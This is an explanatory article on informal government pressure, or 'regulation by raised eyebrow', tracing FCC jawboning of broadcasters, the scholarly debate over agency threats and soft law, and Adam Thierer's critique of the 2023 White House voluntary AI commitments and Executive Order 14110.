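# "Regulation by raised eyebrow": Adam Thierer and the dispute over informal government pressure on AI firms

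## How the Federal Communications Commission steered broadcasters without rules

"Regulation by raised eyebrow" is an American term for steering a regulated firm by showing official displeasure instead of issuing a rule or an order. The term comes from broadcasting, where the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio and television stations, could often change what went on air with a speech or a private meeting. Critics object that officials make policy this way without hearing the public and leave no decision to challenge in court. Defenders say it is quicker and less burdensome than making rules. The debate has since moved to artificial intelligence. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that officials now govern AI firms the same way.

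Formal rulemaking, in the everyday sense, means making binding rules through a public procedure. As the federal trial judge Ferguson (1976) summarised in *Writers Guild of America, West, Inc. v. FCC*, the Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency to publish notice of its proposal, let interested people comment in writing, and state the basis and purpose of the rule it adopts. Courts can then review the rule. Guidance is an agency's published account of how it reads existing law or what it expects of firms, and it is not supposed to create new duties. Jawboning is informal pressure by officials on private firms, through public or private requests, criticism or threats. Soft law covers guidelines, standards, codes and commitments that create expectations but nobody can enforce directly as law.

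### Licences and the "public interest"

A broadcaster does not own its frequency and needs a licence to use it. In the 1970s a licence ran for only three years (Haines, 1981, *The FCC's New Equation for Radio Programming*). The legal standard is service in the "public interest, convenience, and necessity", a version of which Congress put into law in 1927 without explaining it. Chamberlin (1982), in *Lessons in Regulating Information Flow*, thought that the legislators wanted a flexible tool for an unruly new industry. In 1928 the FCC's predecessor used the standard to refuse 62 stations the authority to broadcast, partly because of what some of them had aired. In 1934 Congress expressly applied the standard to renewals as well as new licences.

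Section 326 of the Communications Act denies the FCC "the power of censorship" over broadcasts and forbids any regulation that interferes with free speech by radio. A rule against violent drama in the early evening would have to go through public comment and then survive a court's review under section 326 and the First Amendment. A speech on the same subject faces neither test, and in it the chairman need only remind station owners of their duty to the public. The owners know that the same commissioners will vote on their licence renewals under a standard that has never been clearly defined. Ferguson attributed the FCC's leverage to this combination of uncertain renewals and vague standards. He pointed to a brief in another case, in which the agency's lawyers suggested that it could not write rules on televised violence but maintained that it could consider a station's past programmes at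 renewal.

Stations rarely lost their licences over programming. According to Reason's *FCC Threats Against Jimmy Kimmel Echo a Century of Speech Control* (2025), only one broadcaster, WXUR in Philadelphia, ever lost its licence under the Fairness Doctrine, the FCC's former requirement of balanced coverage, in 1973. But even a delay in renewal can damage a station's credit, make it harder to sell, and hang over it "like a Sword of Damocles", the law professor John Banzhaf wrote in a press release that appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *On the chilling effect, from one of the chillers*. Thierer uses the same image for regulatory threats. Banzhaf welcomed the pressure, having petitioned against a radio station's licence over its use of the name "Redskins" for Washington's football team. The blog published his release as evidence against the FCC's power.

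An example with invented numbers shows why an owner might give way to an unlikely threat. Suppose a station is worth $20 million, and a programme that the chairman has just condemned will earn it $100,000 over the licence term. The owner sees a 1-in-100 chance of losing the licence, which is an expected loss of $200,000. She also sees a 1-in-10 chance of a drawn-out renewal that would cost $500,000 in legal fees and higher borrowing costs, which adds $50,000. Keeping the programme therefore costs her $250,000 on average and dropping it costs $100,000, so she drops it. She would keep it only if she put the chance of losing the licence below 1 in 400. Even if she were sure of winning in court, she would still face the expected $50,000 loss, because the fees and delay come before the ruling.

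Haines described an FCC guideline that let staff routinely approve a licence renewal if a commercial AM station gave at least 8 per cent of its airtime, or an FM station 6 per cent, to non-entertainment programmes. No rule required these minimums, but applications that fell short went to the commissioners, and most stations chose to meet the percentage rather than risk the cost and uncertainty of their review. Observers also called this arrangement regulation by raised eyebrow.

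### An uncertain origin

Nobody has firmly established who coined the phrase. Reason credits Dean Burch, FCC chairman under President Nixon, but gives no source. It was in print by 1975, when David Bazelon, chief judge of the federal appeals court in Washington, wrote of "'raised eyebrow' harassment of vulnerable licensees" (quoted in Sneed 1979, *Writers Guild of America, West, Inc. v. American Broadcasting Co., Inc.*). Bazelon put the words in quotation marks, which suggests that his readers already knew them.

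The practice predates Burch. In 1929 the New York station WEVD, named after the socialist Eugene V. Debs, was accused at licence renewal of being a mouthpiece of the Socialist Party, and according to Reason it backed away from its edgier politics. Burch used the method, whether or not he named it. Nicholas Johnson, a fellow commissioner, testified that the commissioners privately agreed to answer complaints about "topless radio", call-in shows about sex, with a speech by Burch. The FCC later told an appeals court that the speech was only Burch's personal opinion. Ferguson concluded that the agency had known this was false.

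### The drug-lyrics notice of 1971

Songs that seemed to promote illegal drugs were the subject of an FCC notice of March 1971, *Licensee Responsibility to Review Records Before Their Broadcast*. It banned no songs, but it required station managers to make reasonable efforts to learn what lyrics meant before broadcast and then decide whether playing the record was wise. Many in the industry read this as a prohibition. Douglas (1973), dissenting at the U.S. Supreme Court in *Yale Broadcasting Company v. Federal Communications Commission*, wrote that an FCC bureau gave broadcasters the names of 22 "drug oriented" songs five weeks after the notice. He added in a footnote that some stations stopped playing everything by particular artists, whatever the lyrics.

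The FCC then issued a clarifying order, which disclaimed any ban or reprisals but still required stations to know what they were playing. Yale Broadcasting and others challenged the order and lost. Wilkey (1973), in *Yale Broadcasting Company v. Federal Communications Commission*, agreed that a new duty would have required rulemaking, but held that the FCC had only reminded licensees of a duty it had spelled out in 1960, to take responsibility for everything they broadcast. He also upheld the FCC's refusal to rule on whether Yale's compliance plan was adequate. He observed that no one had lost a licence under the order and that Yale's had just been renewed. That is less reassuring than it seems, because stations that drop the records give the FCC no occasion to refuse a renewal. Bazelon, who wanted the full court to rehear the case, thought that the FCC's words made sense only in light of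 its conduct.

### The family viewing hour

Unlike the drug-lyrics order, the campaign that produced television's "family viewing hour" three years later left no published text to challenge in court. Most of what is known about how it worked comes from memos the networks had to hand over after writers and producers sued.

In June 1974 the House Appropriations Committee directed the FCC to report by the end of the year on what it was doing to protect children from violent and obscene programmes, and hinted at punitive action if the agency stayed idle. Only weeks before, Richard Wiley, the chairman, had told a senator that it was too early to act. In October his staff gave him a range of formal options, including proposed rules, and one staff paper favoured a policy statement with an emphasis on "jaw-boning". Wiley thought formal action unwise and legally doubtful under section 326 and the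 First Amendment, so he went to the networks himself, but he let the staff keep drafting. The trade press, which network executives read, reported the drafting, and Ferguson found that this made the threat of rules more credible.

On October 10 Wiley told Illinois broadcasters that if self-regulation failed, "governmental action to protect the public may be required". In November he met the three networks' Washington vice-presidents and then their presidents. He asked them to publish a policy on sex and violence, to put warnings on troubling programmes, and to schedule those programmes later, suggesting 9 p.m. as the earliest time. At the second meeting, on November 22, he raised the possibility of adding questions to the licence renewal form about how stations scheduled such material. David Adams, NBC's vice-chairman, recorded "some not very veiled threats". Five days later Adams advised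 his president that a common approach by all the networks would serve NBC better than "driving the matter to regulatory action". Johnson, who by then chaired a citizens' group on broadcasting, asked to let members of the public observe further talks, but Wiley saw no useful purpose in it.

In December the *New York Times* reported that Wiley might use the prospect of public hearings as leverage. He telephoned the networks to disown the story, but in his call to NBC's president he added that without some agreement there would be a notice of inquiry leading to a policy statement. CBS had been drafting a reply addressed to Wiley. The first known draft addressed to the National Association of Broadcasters (NAB), the industry's trade association, is dated the same day as the *Times* story. Changing the addressee made the move look like self-regulation.

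CBS had its own reasons to want a collective rule. Its president, Arthur Taylor, was partly motivated by sincere concern about violence, but he feared losing viewers to rivals if CBS reduced violence alone. A rule in the NAB's Television Code could bind everyone. NBC and ABC announced their own family-hour policies in early January 1975 but resisted NAB enforcement. When a committee met on January 28, a station executive from Duluth asked why they should not just tell Wiley no. According to ABC's notes, the CBS representative answered that the "Commission would regulate if we did not come up with something". A week later, with the FCC's report to Congress almost due, both networks voted for the code amendment they had opposed. The NAB's television board adopted it on April 8.

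The amendment kept entertainment "inappropriate for viewing by a general family audience" out of the first hour of network prime time and the hour before, roughly 7 to 9 p.m. in the East. Occasional exceptions were to carry on-air warnings. Nobody defined "inappropriate". The NAB's code director advised ABC to avoid "damn" and "hell" in those hours. CBS moved its comedy *All in the Family* to a later slot, and producers testified that they had begun censoring their own scripts. An episode of *Barney Miller* cost $130,000 or more, so producers risked a large loss if they made one that the network had already called unacceptable.

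Ferguson held that the policy would not have existed without Wiley's pressure. The defendants attributed it to Taylor's letter and public concern, but their own memos from the time were strong evidence against this. Ferguson distinguished suggestions from threats, a line between persuasion and coercion that courts still have to draw. He ruled that the FCC may offer broadcasters ideas to consider, but that backing them with "vague or explicit threats of regulatory action" violates the First Amendment, even if the broadcaster also had other reasons for acting. The FCC had also broken the Administrative Procedure Act by making policy for a whole industry without notice or comment. Wiley protested at trial that he had been speaking for parents who wanted a voice, but Ferguson said that Congress had given them a procedure in which to speak for themselves. He held the networks liable as well, for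 carrying out the government's policy instead of using their own judgement.

The judge declared the conduct unlawful but left each broadcaster free to keep the family hour. He refused to order CBS to move *All in the Family* back, because dictating schedules himself would repeat the FCC's offence. He admitted that he could not erase the campaign's effects, since the networks had publicly promised the policy and dropping it would now cause a fuss of its own.

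In 1979 an appeals panel vacated Ferguson's judgment without deciding whether Wiley had broken the law. The most detailed judicial account of the method therefore lost its legal force. Sneed, writing for the panel, held that the FCC should consider the claims against it first, because it knew the industry and the balance that broadcast law tries to strike. He answered the objection that the agency would be judging itself by saying that children answer more openly when asked whether they have been nice than when accused of being naughty. He doubted Ferguson's premise that programme decisions belong to the licensee alone, and was less sure than Ferguson about causation. Jawboning, he wrote, is commonplace in government, "praised as effective leadership by those satisfied with its results" and condemned by the rest, but he conceded that it raised serious constitutional and procedural questions.

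### The agency's defence, and a recent case

James Quello, a commissioner during the campaign and one of the defendants, defended the method. He argued that the FCC regularly receives complaints about programmes, and that one sensible first step is to find out whether broadcasters know about them and will act on their own. The agency can then wait for the results, or write a policy or propose a rule if the industry fails to see how serious the problem is. Quello saw nothing improper in broadcasters acting voluntarily, partly to avoid formal restrictions, and he considered it a matter of taste whether to call the process "regulation by raised eyebrow", "jawboning" or "moral suasion". He thought an effective effort by the industry served the public better than another set of rules in an area the FCC had been reluctant to enter.

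This argument is good when the agency could lawfully adopt the rule it is holding back, because the firm then gives up only what the government could have taken openly. Wiley doubted that the FCC could lawfully adopt such a rule. Quello's account also assumes that the industry recognised the problem itself, but NBC and ABC had told Wiley in November 1974 that their existing policies already dealt with it.

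The FCC has continued to put informal pressure on broadcasters since the family hour. In September 2025 the comedian Jimmy Kimmel joked on ABC about the political reaction to the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Brendan Carr, the FCC chairman, raised the threat of action against broadcast licences and told ABC that the matter could be settled "the easy way or the hard way". ABC suspended Kimmel's show indefinitely, then reversed the decision within days after a public outcry. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican like Carr, called the chairman's behaviour dangerous. Carr has also suggested applying the FCC's rule against news distortion, which the agency had not invoked in more than 30 years, according to Duke Law's *Why the FCC is reviving the news distortion rule* (2025). Reason concedes that outsiders cannot tell how far the threat, rather than worries about its audience, influenced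 ABC. In the 1970s it took a lawsuit and the networks' own memos to establish how far FCC pressure had influenced them.

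## The argument over agency threats and soft law, 2011 to 2022

Quello's defence of the raised eyebrow drew on one agency's dealings with one industry. Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, turned the idea into a general theory in *Agency Threats* (Wu, 2011). An agency threat, in his sense, is a regulator's warning, public or private, that it will act unless firms change their conduct. Wu argued that a threat could serve better than a rule when a technology or business model is new and the facts are unclear and still changing, but that informal methods are much harder to justify in mature, settled industries.

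Jerry Brito (2014), in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, quotes Wu's reasoning at length before attacking it. Without threats, Wu argued, an agency that meets an unfamiliar practice must either make law or leave the practice alone. If it makes law early, it works from poor facts, the law is likely to last a long time, and court challenges prolong the uncertainty. If it waits, firms will settle the industry's norms and business models with nobody representing the public. An agency can issue a threat quickly and can usually retract it if it proves unnecessary.

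One of his examples dates from 2004, when Michael Powell, then chairman of the FCC, gave a speech telling internet providers to respect four "Internet Freedoms", including customers' freedom to use the applications they chose. No FCC rule required this. The agency then investigated Madison River, a small telephone company that was allegedly blocking internet phone calls. In less than a month the company signed a settlement, paid $15,000 and pledged to follow Powell's principles, without admitting wrongdoing. The threat was faster than formal rulemaking, since the FCC did not adopt similar rules through notice and comment until 2010.

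Wu considered some uses of threats presumptively abusive, including attempts to get around explicit limits set by Congress. The family viewing hour was a misuse by Wu's standards, since television was a settled industry by 1974 and section 326 denied the FCC the power of censorship.

### Objections from both sides

Brito was then a researcher at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University. He argued that an agency short of facts has options besides issuing a rule or staying silent. It can hold a workshop, publish a notice of inquiry, or begin a rulemaking and drop it later, and the Administrative Procedure Act allows expedited rules in emergencies. The FCC published a notice of inquiry on internet providers' practices in 2007 and could have done so in 2004. This is true, but an inquiry would not have stopped Madison River from blocking calls in the meantime.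 Agencies can also use fact-finding to apply pressure, as Wiley did when he threatened NBC with a notice of inquiry in December 1974.

Brito's argument about knowledge is more damaging to Wu's case. To show that early rules are risky, Wu cited the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that no central planner can gather the knowledge scattered among people in a market. Brito answers that an official who knows too little to write a good rule also knows too little to issue a good threat. Wu would have to reply that mistakes do less harm when the agency can take them back. But if a mistaken threat does a third of the damage of a mistaken rule, and officials make three times as many mistakes because threats are so easy to issue, the public gains nothing. Brito points out that Wu gave no evidence that agencies withdraw their threats, though Brito is also guessing when he says that officials would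 hold firm to protect their reputations.

Wu also played down the harm that threats do, arguing that firms may ignore them. Brito replies that a threat firms could safely ignore would achieve nothing, and that some threats are hard to ignore or challenge. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, sends companies warning letters that allege a violation and set a deadline. It has sometimes advised government purchasers not to deal with a company until the matter is settled, and when companies sued, it argued that the dispute was not yet ripe for a court to decide. The company is then harmed by an allegation that it cannot get a court to rule on.

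Brito's main objection is that threats violate the rule of law, which in Hayek's sense requires government to act by rules announced beforehand so that people can plan. Wu's list of abuses does not answer this objection, because he named nobody to enforce it. Brito adds that Powell's speech broke the list's terms. In 2010, when the FCC tried to enforce similar principles against Comcast, a federal appeals court held that the agency had no jurisdiction over the company's internet service. That ruling does not resolve the case of Madison River, a telephone company that the FCC investigated under a different part of the law. Brito thought Madison River probably had not broken that law, but the case was settled, so no court decided the question.

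He ends with Buckyballs, sets of small, powerful magnets sold as a desk toy. He says the Consumer Product Safety Commission used threats to drive their maker out of business. The case is an imperfect example of pressure without a rule, because the commission first contacted the company about an age label that did not comply with a binding toy standard. Children had also swallowed such magnets and suffered intestinal blockages.

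Nathan Cortez, a law professor at Southern Methodist University, criticized Wu from the opposite side in *Regulating Disruptive Innovation* (2014), rejecting the premise that agencies should hold back binding rules while an industry is young. His main example was medical software, on which the FDA circulated a draft policy in the late 1980s, never finalized it, and withdrew it in 2005. Cortez concluded that a tentative policy can become a weak permanent one as the industry grows around it. He wanted agencies to regulate earlier and more decisively, and to guard against mistakes by, for example, giving rules expiry dates. If agencies used threats at all, he wanted binding action to follow soon.

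Cortez shows that informal policy is not always temporary, which undercuts Wu's claim that it is flexible. He is less convincing on how readily agencies would correct an early rule. According to the consultancy Deloitte, about two-thirds of federal regulations have never been updated. Thierer cites that figure in his own case for informal governance.

### Permissionless innovation and the hanging sword

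Thierer worked at the Mercatus Center too. Brito thanks him in the reply and quotes an article in which Thierer and Brent Skorup say that fast-moving industries are the last ones regulators should micromanage in advance. Wu, by contrast, saw rapid change as a reason to apply informal pressure.

Thierer calls his general position "permissionless innovation", by which he means that people should be free to try out and sell new inventions without prior approval. He contrasts it with a precautionary approach, under which innovators need official permission first. But in *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, a paper for the American Enterprise Institute, Thierer (2022) accepted that some technologies need immediate formal regulation or even prohibition, especially where the harm is highly probable, irreversible or catastrophic.

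Thierer used his image of the sword of Damocles in *Uncle Sam Wants Your Fitbit*, an essay published in Reason soon after Google bought the thermostat maker Nest in 2014. He argued that governments could no longer control digital networks by command and were turning instead to "nudges", workshops, agency threats (Wu's term) and multistakeholder meetings, in which companies, advocacy groups and officials negotiate shared standards. In his account, officials dangle the sword over innovators and need not let it fall, because the prospect of vague penalties or bad press is enough to intimidate many firms. He wrote that the Commerce Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, had already used this approach on online advertising, biometrics and mobile apps.

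Thierer called many of the FTC's privacy and security recommendations sensible as general guidelines. But he objected that the agency wanted every developer to follow them and wanted the power to fine those who fell short. He worried that developers might end up trying to please Washington instead of their customers. The FTC's settlements with Google and others required privacy audits for 20 years, and he expected regulators to use them to influence the companies' later decisions about data.

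### Soft law as second best

Within a few years Thierer was recommending some of the same tools under the name of soft law. In *Soft Law for Hard Problems* (2018), Hagemann, Skees and Thierer described the "twilight" of traditional regulation for many emerging technologies and its gradual replacement by informal methods, whose risks they also wanted to limit. In American Action Forum's *What Policymakers Need to Know About Soft Law*, Ryan Hagemann saw the change in driverless cars, commercial drones, internet-connected devices and advanced medical technology. A chapter of Thierer's 2020 book *Evasive Entrepreneurs*, which the Mercatus Center's *Soft Law* summarises, presents soft law as a compromise in which innovators keep their freedom to experiment and governments, academics and advocacy groups get some say in how new products develop.

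Thierer's case for soft law is mostly practical. Technology changes faster than law can adjust, which he calls the "pacing problem", and Congress rarely passes technology bills. It has also largely stopped repealing old rules, so opponents of regulation face the same obstacle. In the 2022 paper he therefore called soft law the "second-best option". He also thought the internet had flourished because the Clinton administration left it largely to private agreement in the 1990s, so new services were "born free". His *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Governance in the Obama-Trump Years* extends this history to AI. He read the Transportation Department's guidance on driverless cars, which officials numbered in versions like software, as friendly advice that developers had no reason to fear.

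Soft law has a mixed record, even by the account in Thierer (2020), *Soft Law in U.S. ICT Sectors*. He counts the internet's address system as a success. The federal government gave up its oversight in 2016, after two years of open international negotiation, and left the system to a private non-profit. A scheme for websites to label their own content failed because few sites were willing or able to label pages that changed constantly.

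In that article Thierer also uses the phrase "regulation by raised eyebrow". He credits it to broadcasting insiders, who used it for the FCC's letters of inquiry. These letters asked stations about their programmes, with an implied threat to their licences. Thierer classes both the letters and "agency threats" made in speeches as soft law, so the category he wanted policymakers to embrace included the method he had attacked in Reason.

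The best-known academic defender of soft law for AI is Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University. Brookings' *Soft law as a complement to AI regulation* argued for using soft law alongside regulation. Cary Coglianese, who studied environmental soft law, found much appeal in it but warned decision-makers about its limits, according to Penn Law's *Prof. Coglianese assesses environmental soft law as a governance strategy* (2021). Some of Thierer's free-market allies questioned whether the regulation of new technology can be voluntary and non-coercive, as in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Limits of 'Soft Law' Approach to Tech Regulation*.

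In *A Global Perspective of Soft Law Programs for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Marchant found 634 soft law programmes for AI, such as principles, standards and codes of conduct, published by the end of 2019. They classified each by origin, subject and any means of enforcement. Governments had started 36 per cent of the programmes, and non-profits and private bodies led the rest. Only about 30 per cent mentioned any enforcement mechanism.

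Governments started barely a third of the programmes, so direct official pressure probably does not explain most of them, though private bodies also write codes to head off regulation. The shortage of enforcement is more awkward for soft law's defenders. A programme without enforcement depends on goodwill, reputation or fear of what officials might do next, and officials who want results will be tempted to create that fear. Marchant and Gutierrez continued to support soft law, and the subtitle of their *Soft Law 2.0* (2023) calls it agile and effective.

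### Where cooperation becomes pressure

In his 2020 article Thierer asked where agency advice ends and agency threats begin, and whether it is fair to hold companies to best practices that never went through formal rulemaking. He left both questions for later work. They matter to his position because he had by then described the same project both as advice and as a threat.

In 2012 the White House asked Congress for a privacy law and also called for negotiated codes of conduct. That July the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, brought companies and advocacy groups together to negotiate a code for mobile apps. A year later they finished one on how apps should tell users about data collection. In Reason, Thierer had listed Commerce's efforts on mobile apps as an example of governing by the hanging sword. In 2020 he offered the NTIA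 code as an example of soft law in which "government steers" and "industry rows".

One possible test is openness, and the code does well on it. The NTIA ran an open process that included privacy advocates, whereas Wiley had refused to let members of the public observe his talks with the networks. Álvarez Ugarte (2026), in *Ruling by bullying*, puts most weight on this point. He argues that courts struggle to tell persuasion from coercion without seeing what officials and companies said to each other, and he proposes more disclosure of their routine contacts. Openness makes pressure easier to detect but does not remove it, as Powell's threat in a public speech shows.

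Who drafts the terms matters less. Companies and advocates worked out the details of the app code within principles the White House had already chosen. But the broadcasters' own trade association wrote the family viewing hour into its code, and Ferguson still traced the policy to the government.

Legal authority is a better guide. The NTIA does not regulate app developers, but the FTC can act against deception, so a company that publicly adopted the code and then broke it would risk a case under existing law. Warning the company of that risk only informs it of existing law. A threat to do something the government has no power to do is harder to defend, for the reason that applied to Quello's argument. Yet Thierer does not consistently draw the line here. In 1994 video-game makers, facing congressional hearings and proposed laws on violent games, set up a ratings board that he considers relatively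 effective. States later passed laws restricting children's access to such games, and lost in court. The industry had regulated itself partly to avoid the kind of restrictions that courts later rejected.

The clearest difference between the cases is how freely a company could refuse. An app developer needed no federal licence, so it could decline the code without giving an official power over its business. A station owner who defied Wiley would have needed the FCC's approval again within three years. Privacy groups, like app developers, had no licence to lose, and those that wanted comprehensive restraints walked out of the NTIA's negotiations over a facial recognition code in 2015. By this test the app code was mostly cooperation. There was some pressure, because the White House was seeking a law at the same time and the FTC was bringing privacy cases against large technology companies.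 But Congress never passed the law, and a developer who stayed out had made no promise that the FTC could enforce.

The same test exposes a difficulty in Thierer's case for soft law. He wrote in 2022 that when agencies rely on it, hard law is "always waiting in the wings", through deceptive-practices claims, product recalls and lawsuits. Agency threats also depend on the possibility of later legal action. Thierer could reply that the hard-law remedies punish harm after the fact, under existing laws, whereas an agency threat changes what firms do before anyone has shown any harm. That difference is real and fits permissionless innovation. But the remedies he accepts in the 2022 paper include the FTC's authority over unfair and deceptive practices, which is also the power behind what he called the "intimidation game" in Reason. A firm's freedom to refuse depends on how much discretion the law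 gives the official and what else the firm needs from the government.

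## The White House commitments and Thierer's critique, 2023 and 2024

In May 2023 President Biden and Vice President Harris called in the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to stress their responsibility for safe AI. On July 21 those four companies, along with Amazon, Meta and Inflection, announced eight voluntary commitments at the White House. No federal statute required the commitments, and by October Thierer was describing them as concessions made under pressure.

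### What the companies promised

The text of the commitments, published in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), is about three pages long. The companies promised to test their models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, hacking and self-replication. Outside experts were to do some of this red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The companies also agreed to share information about risks with each other and with governments, protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and reward outsiders who reported weaknesses. The other four promises were to mark AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on what new models could and could not do, study social risks such as discrimination, and apply AI to problems like cancer and climate change.

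Promises that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful than any model already released, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 were already out. A company could therefore keep much of what it promised without changing a product already on sale.

Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined the commitments in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the September version applied to models more powerful than the signing company's own best model, which brought in firms far from the frontier.

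The administration said openly that it wanted binding law. The July text called the promises "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and companies intended to keep them until regulations on the same subjects took effect. In September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described them as a bridge to government action. A company could take this as a plain account of the president's plans, or as a hint that cooperative firms would get a gentler law.

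### If a company broke its word

The commitments carried no penalties, but the FTC can act against deception, so VentureBeat's *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards* was only partly right to describe them as unenforceable. Reed Smith's *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services* (2026) describes the legal test for deception as whether a material claim, omission or practice is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer.

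*Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023), a legal commentary published four days after the ceremony, applied this power to the pledges. Senior officials of each company had publicly affirmed the commitments, and some companies repeated them on their websites. If a company skipped the testing it had promised, its statement would be false and the FTC could bring a case. The agency had already brought many such cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two voluntary programmes for moving Europeans' data to the United States. A promise to "prioritize" research would be much harder to enforce than a promise to test, although the FTC considers the overall impression a statement leaves on ordinary people, not only its exact words.

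Furchtgott-Roth and Arner (2023) objected to this route in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Artificial Regulation*, a commentary for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank. They cited a *Washington Post* report in which an unnamed FTC official said that departures from the pledges might count as deceptive. They argued that the FTC was not a party to the agreement and had no statutory authority over its subject, so a judge might well ask how the agency could enforce it. But the FTC does not need to be a party to a promise to bring a deception case, because it is enforcing the law against misleading consumers. Their complaint about procedure is stronger, because officials who intend to enforce something normally explain in public how they will do it, and here the companies had only an anonymous remark in a newspaper.

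Furchtgott-Roth and Arner also doubted that the companies had signed voluntarily. They wrote that willing companies could have signed from their own offices, and that it was "likely fair to assume" that the White House had offered concessions and might have threatened firms that refused. They produced no memo or witness to support this. The ceremony is weak evidence of a threat, since the companies had their own reasons to want the publicity. The timing of an FTC investigation into OpenAI is more suggestive, because news of it leaked about a week before the company signed. A firm under investigation has a reason to stay on good terms with the government, though nothing in the public record connects the two events.

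### The order of October 2023

On October 30, 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which made part of the voluntary programme compulsory. Under the order (Federal Register, 2023), the Commerce Department had to require companies developing the most powerful general-purpose models to report their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of their red-team tests. Until the department set its own threshold, this applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report them. A cluster running at that speed would reach the training threshold in 11 to 12 days.

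This part of the order was a published command, not regulation by raised eyebrow. It cited the Defense Production Act, and a company that thought the Act did not reach that far could have challenged it in court. Other parts come closer to what Thierer feared. The order directed the Department of Homeland Security to incorporate the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), into guidelines for operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. It then directed officials to take steps to mandate those guidelines "through regulatory or other appropriate action". It also encouraged the FTC to consider using its existing powers, including rulemaking, on AI.

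President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). According to CIO Dive, he called the requirement to submit safety tests overly burdensome and hostile to innovation, though his administration returned to some of the same tasks in a 2026 order. Nobody withdrew the voluntary commitments, so this informal policy remained in place after the order was revoked.

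### Thierer's argument

Thierer set out his critique in press interviews, in congressional testimony and in the R Street Institute's *White House Executive Order Threatens to Put AI in a Regulatory Cage*, which he wrote on the day of Biden's order. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. Congress is stalled and will not pass a comprehensive AI law soon.
2. The White House and the agencies fill the gap informally, out of public view.
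3. Companies that fear the president comply, whether or not he ever acts.
4. Agencies gradually convert voluntary guidelines into requirements.

The result, in his phrase, is a "back-door regulatory regime" for which Congress never voted.

Thierer was right about Congress, which passed no comprehensive AI law in 2023 or 2024. He told The Washington Times (2024) that "so much AI regulation is going to happen off the books", through "jawboning, regulatory intimidation and sometimes just direct threats". That describes the pledges better than the order, which was the administration's main action on AI and appeared in full in the Federal Register. His objections to the order's reporting requirement were mostly about legal authority.

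Thierer's argument depends mostly on his claim about fear. He again invoked the sword of Damocles and said that a company worried about the president's displeasure is "probably going to fall in line with whatever they want". He named no company that had acted against its own judgement out of such fear. The evidence was far better for the family viewing hour, where the networks' own notes recorded Wiley's threats. There is also some evidence that companies could stay out of the White House commitments. Apple did not sign them for a year, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, never did, although it signed a similar set of international commitments in Seoul in 2024. However, the White House may not have asked them to sign.

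AI companies had no federal licence to renew, but Thierer pointed to other ways the government could put pressure on them. One was procurement, since an administration that buys a great deal of software can use its contracts to influence how suppliers build it. He also saw the order as an invitation to the FTC, then under Lina Khan, to act as the country's AI regulator without new legislation. Both are plausible sources of leverage, but they would affect a company with large federal contracts or a pending investigation much more than a start-up with neither.

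Thierer could cite the text of the order to support his prediction that guidance would turn into rules, since it called for that conversion and set a timetable. If Homeland Security took the full 180 days for its guidelines, officials had until late December 2024 to start on a mandate. Trump revoked the order four weeks later, so the prediction was never properly tested. The plan also covered infrastructure operators, not AI developers as such. If the agencies had used formal rulemaking, the guidelines would have become binding through a process with public comment and court review, but the order also allowed "other appropriate action", which could have been less open.

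### His remedy

In March 2024 Thierer testified at a House subcommittee hearing titled "White House Overreach on AI". He said Biden's order turned the Defense Production Act "on its head" by restraining innovation with a law meant to encourage production, and he cited a letter from 20 state attorneys general who made the same complaint. He also said the order treated new AI services as "guilty until proven innocent". That phrase overstates the reporting duty, which required companies to tell the government about their models but not to wait for permission to release them.

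He asked Congress to write a national framework that would make freedom to innovate the default and override conflicting state laws. Existing agencies would apply the powers they already had, such as product recalls and civil rights law, in their own sectors instead of answering to a new AI regulator. Companies and other interested groups would negotiate the details as evolving standards, as they had in the NTIA's talks and in NIST's work on its framework. He had recommended this kind of soft law since 2018, but now he also wanted an act of Congress to keep the executive within limits.

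Thierer's remedy requires Congress to act, but his argument begins with Congress being paralyzed. His partial answer was that consumer protection and anti-fraud laws, which need no new vote, would probably be the most important tools for AI anyway. But those laws include the FTC's authority over deception, which also gave the voluntary pledges some legal force. If Thierer accepts that authority as a proper way to deal with AI, he cannot easily object to a case against a company that promised safety tests and did not run them, though he can still object to officials pressing the company to make the promise.

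Thierer correctly identified one practical weakness of executive orders when he warned, in a footnote to his testimony, that a later president could change one "with the stroke of a pen". Trump did so ten months later.

### Quick and familiar, or too weak

Defenders of the pledges can point out that the administration had a signed text less than three months after the chief executives' meeting, while Congress was still holding hearings. There was also little agreement on what a rule should require. Safety evaluation was, in the text's words, "an open area of scientific inquiry", and a regulation written that summer would have had to prescribe tests that nobody had standardised. Wu had similarly defended agency threats as a way to act on a new technology before the facts settle.

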